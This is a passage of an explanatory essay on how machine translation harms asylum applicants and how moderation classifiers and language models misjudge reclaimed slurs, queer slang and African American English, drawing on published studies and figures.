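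Five years later, Instagram, owned by the same company (now called Meta), inserted the word "terrorists" into a translation of a user's profile. The profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". 404 Media reported that the "See translation" button turned this into "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." When the user removed the English word and the flag, the translation became "Thank God".

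This small experiment shows that the Arabic phrase was not enough to produce the insult. The user removed the word "Palestinian" and the flag at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better test would have replaced only "Palestinian", say with "Jordanian".

Meta apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations", but 404 Media noted six days later that the company still hadn't explained what had happened. A profile containing only three fragments gives a translation model little context. Just as Whisper invents sentences when the audio is silent, the model may have completed the fragments with words that often appeared near "Palestinian" in its training text, much of which presumably came from news about conflict. If so, the insult came from an association in the training data rather than a misreading of the Arabic.

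### Errors that come back clean

A common precaution is to translate the English back into the original language and ask the speaker whether the result is still right. This catches some errors but hides others. The table applies this check to the kinds of mistake described above, using translations a typical system might produce.

| Original | Intended meaning | Wrong English | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
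| *Mā hagha wəlid* | I saw him | We saw him | *Mung hagha wəlid* |
| *Llegó y me amenazó* | She arrived and threatened me | He arrived and threatened me | *Llegó y me amenazó* |
| *mi jefe* | my father | my boss | *mi jefe* |
| *Julio* | Julio (a man's name) | July | *julio* |

The Pashto speaker would notice *mung*, which means "we". The Spanish speakers would see their own words, apart from a lowercase *j*, and would approve a false statement. Back-translation misses a mistake when the wrong English translates back into the speaker's own words, which can easily happen if those words were ambiguous. A plain question, such as "Was this person a man or a woman?", would work better.

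Without such a check, neither side is likely to find the mistake, because the applicant can't read the English and the official can't read the original. Gabriel Nicholas, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that the potential for errors to go uncaught is therefore very high. A Lowy Institute opinion piece on AI in asylum systems cites a warning from Australia's accreditation body for translators that even fluent output in low-resource languages can contain errors that non-speakers can't detect.

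Current language models should avoid some of these errors. Older systems typically translated one sentence at a time, but a newer model can process a complete statement and may infer from a later paragraph that the *jefe* lives with the applicant's mother, or that the narrator was alone. The documented incidents date from 2017 to 2023, so they can't show how often today's models would make the same errors. A model that translates Spanish or French well may still translate Pashto poorly, because it was trained on far less Pashto text.

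Even a very accurate system can be risky for asylum claims, because a long statement gives it many chances to go wrong. Suppose that software changes a fact in only 1 sentence in 100, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting all 200 sentences of a statement right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of such statements would contain at least one changed fact. Real errors cluster, as the repeated "we" did, so the true share would be lower. Even so, an average score per sentence is a poor guide to how many applicants end up with a false statement. An evaluation for asylum work should count whole statements in which a name, date, place or person has changed, separately for each language.

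### What American agencies do now

The Trump administration has cut language services since early 2025 and encouraged agencies to use software for some of the remaining services. In February 2025 EOIR, the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, cancelled its 2023 memo on language access. The memo said that people with limited English must have an interpreter in court and often need translation outside it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, EOIR argued in the cancellation notice that many people may not need language services or may choose to do without them. The memo had based its requirement on the right to a fair hearing under immigration law and the Constitution, and the cancellation does not remove that right.

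In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order. In April the Justice Department withdrew its long-standing guidance on helping people with limited English. In a July memo it told agencies to consider offering some services only in English and to save money with AI and machine translation, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the memo recommends the technology for government material that still needs translating.

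ICE then stopped requiring new recruits to take a five-week Spanish course. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its parent department, told The Intercept that a "more robust translation service" for all officers had replaced the course, but didn't say which service (*ICE Removes Spanish-Language Training Requirement for New Recruits*, 2025). Scott Shuchart, a former ICE official, objected that officers would now rely on commercial tools untested in law enforcement during life-and-death encounters. DHS replied in effect that officers meet people from all over the world. It has a point, since five weeks of Spanish won't make anyone an interpreter and won't help with a Pashto speaker. But an officer who knows some Spanish may at least notice when a translation is absurd.

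It is unclear which translation tools ICE officers use. In November 2025, two DHS officials said that ICE hadn't yet bought the translation technology it had promised, according to NBC News' *ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents* (2025). But DHS's public list of its AI systems, updated in July 2026, gives June 2025 as the start date for Real-Time Language Translation Services, a tool ICE developed with Microsoft Azure. These accounts could both be true if the officials meant devices for arrests in the field and the list refers to a tool for interviews.

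FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) notes that the January version of the list still described this tool as not yet in use. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised DHS for disclosing the supplier, risks and safeguards, but criticised it for using the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public list showed it was in use.

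The department previously listed the tool among systems that don't affect people's rights, partly on the ground that officers would not use it alone for vital materials. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* disagreed, arguing that officers would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines, and that people tend to defer to a machine's output. DHS now rates the tool as high-impact, the category for systems whose output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety.

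Federal rules require agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, and provide safeguards and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any system that didn't comply by 3 April 2026. DHS published its updated entries more than three months later, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met the deadline. The requirements FedScoop lists are procedural, and none sets a minimum accuracy for a particular language.

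Other uses face lighter rules. ICE uses a language model to summarise tips from the public, translating those not in English, and the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* classes it as not high-impact. Staff use the summaries to pick out urgent cases before they read the details, so a mistranslated tip could send officers after the wrong person, as a mistranslated greeting did in 2017. The immigration courts have no general ban on generative AI and no rule that people must disclose its use, according to Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court*. A judge may therefore have no way of knowing that software translated a statement.

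### When there is no interpreter

Many asylum applicants don't have the competent human translator that critics usually compare machine translation with. The ACLU of Florida reports that immigration judges have ordered asylum seekers back to the countries they fled for failing to complete the form in English, even where no language help was available. It adds that courts can't find adequate interpreters for some languages, which keeps people in detention longer. US Citizenship and Immigration Services went back to requiring applicants to bring their own interpreters to asylum interviews outside court. In *Petition for Rulemaking* (2024), the ACLU and 52 other organisations ask the government to provide interpreters.

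Volunteers can't easily fill the gap. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, had four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as the year before. ICE spent $4.5 million on professional interpretation, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, according to an ICE fact sheet (2025), and its requests for written translation and transcription rose by 57% in a year. That increase suggests demand would be high even without the recent cuts.

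For somebody in detention with a deadline approaching, a flawed translation may well be better than an empty form. The app let Carlos write an application when he had no other way to do so, but it also put false details before the court. A mistranslated statement can do harm that a missing one can't, because an applicant who later tells the truth through a good interpreter will seem to have changed their story.

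The incident reports cannot show whether machine translation or no translation is worse on average, because they include no comparable group of applicants who had no translation. A proper comparison would follow similar applicants who used an app, a human translator or neither, and check how many filed on time, how many statements contained false facts and how the claims ended. Withholding help from some applicants would be unethical, but researchers could compare detention centres that already offer different kinds of help.

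Translators disagree about how much to use the software. The Refugee Translation Project refuses to use it at all. Harris-Hernandez says it mainly benefits companies that sell translations from languages they don't know. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation and once worked for Google Translate, accepts it as an aid as long as a person finishes the translation. Tarjimly's chief operations officer, Sara Haj-Hassan, likewise says nobody should fully trust such translations without human review.

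An agency with too few people to review every page could start with the passages that matter most to the decision. It could keep the original text or recording and mark the English as machine-translated. Before a judge relies on a sentence that seems to contradict the applicant's other evidence, a person could retranslate it, which in the Afghan woman's case would have meant checking a single pronoun.

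## Queer speech flagged as hateful

Classifiers can misjudge a post even when they receive its exact words. In an example from *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* by Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), a Twitter user with non-binary pronouns wrote, "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". That user is wishing for company at work, but a straight person could write the same words sarcastically to complain about a queer coworker they already have.

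Reclaimed slurs make such sentences common. Members of the group that a slur targets (the in-group) may use it with pride or affection, but it is usually an insult when outsiders (the out-group) use it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the group offers the word as an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word to show closeness but still object to it from outsiders, as with the n-word. People also repeat slurs to describe abuse they have suffered, to quote somebody or to discuss the word itself.

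Dorn and colleagues recount an early example from *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), in which Perspective API rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

Perspective's toxicity score measures rudeness rather than hatred, which helps explain the result. Drag performers can score high for the mock insults they trade, partly to build solidarity, while a white nationalist can score low by arguing politely for expelling minorities. The study shows that the score is a poor guide to hate, but it doesn't show that any platform removed the drag queens' tweets.

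### A test built from real tweets

Dorn and colleagues began with 3 million tweets from about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for posts that used a slur without apparent hostility but that Detoxify, a freely available classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, then filled the gap in each template with each of eight slurs. They called the result QueerReclaimLex.

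Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the posts, two to each post. They judged each post once as if its author were in-group and once as if its author were out-group. They considered 15.5% of posts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was out-group. The right decision therefore depends on the author for about two-thirds of the posts, and a classifier that receives only the text will be wrong about one of the two authors in those cases.

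Part of this difference comes from the researchers' definition of harm. Under their written rules, using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority counted as harmful only when an out-group member did it. A post by an in-group author counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism. With a different definition, annotators might have labelled more in-group posts harmful, especially those that apply a slur to someone else.

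The researchers then tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models, all now old. They used in-group judgements of 752 posts as the standard, by which about 117 posts were harmful. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful posts (a recall of 0.97), but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful (a precision of 0.18). It must therefore have flagged about 628 posts, including about 515 of the 635 harmless ones, or four in five. Flagging every post would have given a precision of 0.155, which is only slightly lower.

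This rate doesn't apply to queer people's posts in general. Every template came from a tweet that one classifier had already scored as toxic, and most of the test posts contain a slur that the original author didn't choose.

The language models' scores also depended strongly on which slur appeared. When the models had no information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores. It explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

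### Telling the model who wrote the post

Dorn and colleagues next added a sentence to the prompt saying that an in-group member had written the post. This alone improved the results only slightly. GPT-3.5's F1 score rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, while the scores of LLaMA 2 and Mistral barely changed.

They then added four worked examples, each with a post, its author's group, a harm score and an explanation. In one, a trans person describes a customer who refused to pay for her coffee because of who was serving it, and quotes the customer's slur. According to the explanation, it isn't harmful for a trans person to talk about being called a slur. The table gives approximate error counts, calculated from each model's precision and recall.

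| Model | Harmless posts flagged (of 635), text only | Harmless posts flagged, with author and examples | Harmful posts missed (of 117), text only | Harmful posts missed, with author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 515 | 235 | 4 | 12 |
| LLaMA 2 | 450 | 135 | 12 | 26 |
| Mistral | 240 | 70 | 41 | 84 |

All three models wrongly flagged far fewer harmless posts, but they also missed more harmful ones. Mistral mostly flagged fewer posts of both kinds. LLaMA 2 became better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, and its F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 also appears to have used the information about the author and not simply become more lenient. When the prompt said that an outsider had written the post, it caught 80% of the harmful posts, up from 64%.

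Some posts show by their wording that the author is in-group, for instance by saying "some of us". Dorn and colleagues tested models separately on 464 such posts and found that no model had an F1 above 0.24. They conclude that models do worst on the posts where in-group authorship is clearest.

The F1 scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. The recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. With so few harmful posts, even a few false flags make precision and F1 low, so the false positive rate is a fairer comparison. From the text alone, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts whose wording reveals the author, which is still very high but lower than the roughly 80% it flagged in the whole set. Mistral with worked examples had the highest F1 score, 0.24. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless posts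 but missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones.

### Guessing the author from a profile

Platforms usually don't know whether a user is gay or trans, but a profile may contain clues. One Spanish user in the data for MultiPRIDE, a research competition, describes herself in her profile with *bollera*, a slur for lesbians. In a tweet, she wishes good afternoon to "maricones, bolleras" and other LGBT people. The competition asked teams to detect reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ terms in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 teams submitted 61 sets of results based on the text alone and 27 that could also use information about the author.

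Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge from each tweet and profile whether the user seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or to support it. They trained a second model to make the same judgement, then combined it with a classifier for reclaimed language. Adding the second model didn't improve the results. In Italian, F1 was 0.88 with it and 0.90 without it, and in Spanish, F1 was 0.64 with it and 0.67 without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

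The simpler classifier also took the profiles as input, so the result shows only that an explicit guess at identity added nothing to the profile text. Information about authors may still be useful. The guess was also only loosely related to how people used the words. DeepSeek classified about 40% of users as affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones contained a reclaimed use.

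There are also good reasons not to predict authors' identities for moderation. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and say they used the labels only for training. Chance and colleagues oppose the practice entirely because it supports surveillance. A hostile user could also add a rainbow flag to a profile to avoid moderation.

Results varied greatly by language. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, report an F1 for reclaimed uses of 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. Tedeschini and Fasulo attribute their own better Italian results to an Italian model that had already learned to detect hate speech. But Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues used the same text model for all three languages and still did best in Italian, so differences in the tweets or their labels probably matter too. HB, Ptaszynski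 and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, found that the best threshold for calling a use reclaimed also differed by language, so a platform that sets a single threshold will serve some users worse.

### When community members disagree

The usual remedy for labels made by outsiders is to recruit annotators from the community concerned. Chance and colleagues tested how well such annotators agree with each other. They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word (here the slur for gay men), the n-word and the b-word (a slur for women). Twenty-one annotators completed the labelling, each for a slur reclaimed by a community they belong to.

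The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| If the author is in-group, is the use reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| If the author is in-group, should a moderation model report it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If the author is out-group, should a moderation model report it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
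| Average agreement in the study | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The averages also cover questions about the slur's target and context, including an optional one on which people hardly agreed. But agreement was low even on whether a post was derogatory. Dorn and colleagues' annotators, who worked from a detailed definition of harm, agreed much more often, with an overall kappa of 0.76. Chance and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no training and wanted their own views.

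Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. If two annotators each say "report" for 95 posts in 100, they will agree on about 90 by chance, so even a few disagreements can push alpha to zero or below. This may partly explain the alpha of −0.06 for outsiders' use of the n-word. It doesn't explain the low scores on whether a use was reclaimed, because the annotators all gave the same answer for only 11% to 13% of posts.

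Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators disagreed about a tweet saying that women "want a lemonade moment so bad" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other differences were personal. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-slur because they saw it as a word that gay men who aren't trans had reclaimed. In that view, a trans person who uses it is an outsider to the group that reclaimed it, even though both belong to the LGBTQ+ community.

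The annotators came from Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three networks for people in AI research. They can't represent their communities, and a more varied group might well disagree even more.

For each post, Chance and colleagues also took the difference between Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was in-group and 0.14 if the author was out-group. The tool therefore scores posts with the n-word much as Black annotators would judge them if an outsider had written them. No post with the word scored below 0.40. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. Perspective also scored a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once as an attack, because the joke used the British slang word for cigarettes.

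### Eight language models and a written policy

Chance and Chang tested Perspective API and eight language models on the same 300 posts. Four of the models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard). Chance and Chang judged the results against the annotators' majority answer to whether each use was reclaimed, supposing the post's author was in-group. By that standard, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

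Across all three slurs, the models' agreement with the majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where every score except Llama 3's 0.04 was negative. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use in the tweets and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it mainly to catch harmful requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang accept that the result doesn't show that it fails at that job. Still, the result shows that platforms shouldn't use it to screen posts like these.

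To test whether better instructions would help, Chance and Chang then gave the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation a prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told them to assume an in-group author. This raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat.

Adding a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study, though mainly because it flagged less of everything. The new score was still below the 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would give.

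Chance and Chang conclude from these results that it matters little whether a developer built a model for moderation. They think it matters more whether users can see and change the model's policy, though definitions alone can't give a model the contextual judgement it needs.

### How far the labels support the conclusion

The majority labels limit how well any model could do. If six annotators judged each post and always split four to two, a community member picked at random would match the majority label two-thirds of the time. With 59% of the labels "reclaimed", that gives a kappa of about 0.33, only slightly above the best model's 0.30. A low kappa here is therefore weak evidence that a model understands reclaimed language less well than a typical community member.

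This affects the n-word result most. The models' scores follow the annotators' agreement on whether a use was reclaimed, which was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and about zero for the n-word. If annotators agree no more often than chance, their majority label is close to random, and no model can match it reliably. With only 100 posts per slur, the slightly negative scores are also hard to tell from zero. The same problem weakens the finding about ShieldGemma and the n-word, since even a model that separated the two uses perfectly would show similar shifts if the labels were mostly noise.

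Chance and Chang acknowledge that the annotators often disagreed, but conclude that these systems burden Black users disproportionately. The comparison with Perspective API is better evidence for this, because it uses the share of annotators who wanted a post reported and doesn't need a majority label. The models' written explanations also offer some support. They often mentioned LGBTQ people when explaining reclaimed uses of the f-word, but rarely named Black people for the n-word until the prompt mentioned in-group membership. This suggests a gap in what the models learned, but it doesn't measure their mistakes.

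The labels are also based on the assumption that the author is in-group, but the first prompt gave the models no information about the author. When the annotators made no assumption about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the use derogatory. A model that gave this answer could therefore be marked wrong in the study even though many community members agreed with it. The second prompt added both the assumption about the author and the definitions, so either may have produced the gains.

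Another difficulty is that Chance and Chang counted every use as derogatory unless it was reclaimed. A post about cigarettes is neither, but they would presumably count it as derogatory and mark a model wrong for not flagging it.

The eight models date from 2024, and the open general-purpose ones have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study gives good reason not to assume that a purpose-built moderation model will handle reclaimed slurs well, but it can't show how well the best current models handle them.

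### Queer slang without slurs

Classifiers also flag queer slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 slang terms from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Researchers labelled the examples, and 33 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked a sample.

Two older classifiers were tested on the collection. One, which the makers of the Dolma training dataset use to filter text, flagged 7.8% of the examples, or about 266. The other, a version of HateBERT, flagged 31.2%, or about 1,061. All of these flags were wrong. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some examples with drag terms such as "throw shade" (to insult subtly) and "drag family" scored just as high. The classifiers may also have treated "cunty", which is praise in queer slang, as the ordinary insult it comes from.

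These percentages would need to be compared with those for similar slang from other groups to show unequal error. Differences within queer slang are more informative. Small language models predicted slang from African American and Latino queer communities less well than other queer slang. Much queer slang comes from African American English, which classifiers also flag too often when it contains no slurs.

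Developers who filter training data with such classifiers lose harmless examples that could be useful. After Veloso and colleagues trained a small model further on their collection, it predicted queer slang better and showed less anti-queer bias on a test. This suggests that harmless examples written by queer people can help, at least in small models.

Slang can affect a chatbot's replies as well as moderation. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint found that replies from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 expressed more negative emotion when prompts contained queer slang.

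Newer models know much of this vocabulary. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked models to define queer terms and checked 200 of the definitions by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. Many errors involved words with an everyday meaning, such as "bear", which in gay slang means a large, hairy man. When the prompt said that the term was queer slang and included an example sentence, all of Claude's definitions and 90% of Llama's were correct. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both worked it out from the sentence.

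This task was easier than moderation because the researchers had removed hostile and ambiguous examples and told the models in the prompt that they were dealing with queer slang. Some otherwise correct definitions left out information a moderator needs, either that a community had reclaimed the term or that it could hurt people when outsiders used it.

Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it was for the classifiers in the drag queen study. The tests don't show how often a current model would flag a reclaimed slur, and a better vocabulary doesn't give a model any information about who wrote a post. Testing current models on QueerReclaimLex, with and without information about the author, would be useful, especially if the results included false positive rates as well as F1.

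### Abuse that gets through

A classifier that lets through more reclaimed slurs will often let through more abuse. In the out-group version of QueerReclaimLex, annotators considered about 528 of 641 posts harmful. Working from the text alone, GPT-3.5 missed about 190 of these and Mistral about 360. Perspective API's precision and F1 imply that it caught about 28%. These posts are harder to classify than most abuse because they come from tweets that weren't originally hostile. Still, the results show that a tool can be both too harsh on queer authors and too lenient on people who attack them.

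Moderation tools also miss blunter abuse. One post in Chance and colleagues' collection told somebody to shut up and called them a name based on the f-word. At least 90% of the annotators would have wanted it reported if an outsider had written it, but Perspective gave it a score of 0.10 or less. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero.

An exemption for reclaimed language would therefore need an accurate detector. The English results from Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues work out to 19 of 59 reclaimed uses found, with 45 other posts wrongly marked as reclaimed. A platform that exempted every post this system marked would protect less than a third of the reclaimed uses and exempt more posts wrongly than correctly. Not all of the wrongly exempted posts would be hateful, and the system was deliberately small, but this would still be a poor result for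 the people the exemption is supposed to help.

Some services treat almost any slur as harmful. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service did so even in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". Flagging that sentence isn't clearly a mistake, because many members of the targeted group would object to it from an outsider. But the same rule would also remove a lesbian's use of a slur to describe herself.

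One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether removing a post to spare one person would be worth the harm to others who use the word themselves. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending the rest to human reviewers. Those reviewers would need to know the community and see more than the text of a single post. Even then, the disagreement among the 21 annotators suggests that reviewers would often reach different decisions, so the people who wrote the posts would also need a way to appeal.

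## Written dialect and second-language English judged offensive or machine-made

Software can misjudge a post that contains no slurs. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African American English the two sentences can mean the same thing, because "his ass" can stand for "him".

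AI-text detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether a person or a language model wrote it, have wrongly marked many essays by second-language students as machine-written.

### How often classifiers flagged African American English

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. In one, paid online workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets into "hate speech", "offensive" and "none". In the other, they had sorted about 100,000 tweets into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "none".

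Tweets don't come with a dialect label, so the researchers inferred each tweet's dialect with an existing model, trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations matched to census figures on race and ethnicity. The model rates a tweet as more likely to be in African American English if it contains words typical of Black neighbourhoods, and more likely to be "white-aligned" if it contains words typical of white neighbourhoods.

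They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen.

| Training collection | Type of error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly marked "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

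The classifiers flagged too many of one group's tweets and too few of the other's. The 46.3% is a share of all tweets that annotators hadn't labelled "offensive", including some they had labelled "hate speech", so not all of these errors involved harmless tweets.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five collections, including versions of the two above. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly black-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned. The table shows how often each classifier applied its main negative label.

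| Training tweets | Who labelled them | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 | Online workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 91,951 | Online workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| 6,909 | Activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled these millions of tweets for abuse, so the percentages are flagging rates, not false positive rates. If black-aligned tweets contained more real abuse, a perfect classifier would also flag more of them.

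Davidson and colleagues partly tested this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either the n-word or the b-word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. But the two words are too rare to explain the overall difference. The first classifier marked 22% of black-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful, against 8% of white-aligned ones. Flagging every tweet with either word would account for only about 3 of those 14 percentage points. Other swear words could account for more.

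### From annotators' labels to the classifier

Davidson and colleagues' classifiers give each word or short phrase a higher weight the more strongly it is associated with abusive tweets in the training data. They judge a new tweet by adding up the weights. Suppose 100 training tweets contain "finna" ("about to"), and annotators labelled 80 of them offensive, some because of a swear word elsewhere in the tweet and some because they misread a joke. "Finna" then gets a high weight, and "finna cook dinner" scores as more offensive than "about to cook dinner". A neural network learns more complicated patterns, but from the same labels.

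The way researchers choose tweets for labelling can make this worse. They built the 25,000-tweet collection by searching Twitter for terms from a list of hateful words, some of which are common in African American English. Annotators labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and 17% "none". A classifier trained on the collection therefore sees many examples of African American English that contain a listed word and few examples of everyday conversation in the dialect.

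Sap and colleagues tested how far the annotators themselves contribute by having separate groups of online workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the text, the second also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and the third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

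| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Prompted to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the one in personal offence among workers told the tweet's dialect. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so some of the "offensive" labels in such collections must depend on what annotators know about the writer. The experiment can't show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

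Annotators' beliefs also affect how they label dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Recruiting well-intentioned annotators does not guarantee fair labels. In Davidson and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists marked black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

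Developers can also try to correct the classifier after the data is labelled. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training. They trained a second program to detect African American English from the classifier's internal numbers, and trained the classifier to predict the toxicity labels while making the second program fail. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and hardly affected overall performance. But they measured performance by treating the original annotators' labels as correct.

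### When the dialect label is itself a guess

All these comparisons depend on a model that infers dialect from words, and it makes mistakes. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with the race that Twitter users reported in a survey. This is partly because many African Americans don't tweet in African American English and some people who do aren't African American. The results for "African American English" therefore shouldn't be read as error rates for Black users.

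A more serious problem is that the same words may affect both measurements. If a swear word is common in Black neighbourhoods, it raises both a tweet's dialect estimate and the tweet's chance of being flagged. The flagged tweets would then tend to be "African American English" partly because of how the researchers sorted them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) followed up on one of the collections in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* and found two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of them strongly associated with African American English. Subject, dialect and abuse labels are hard to separate in such data.

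Random mistakes in the dialect labels would instead mix the two groups together and make a real gap look smaller.

The best answer to the objection is a comparison that needs no dialect model. Sap and colleagues ran their first classifier on tweets by 374 African American and 3,184 white people who had reported their own race. It gave the African Americans' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for the white users' tweets, a ratio of 1.5. When tweets were sorted by inferred dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1. The gap is smaller with self-reported race but doesn't disappear, so the sorting method can't fully explain it. This comparison still assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, which the researchers state but don't test.

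### The same message in two dialects

Language models can judge the writer as well as the text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test, in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners what the speaker is like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

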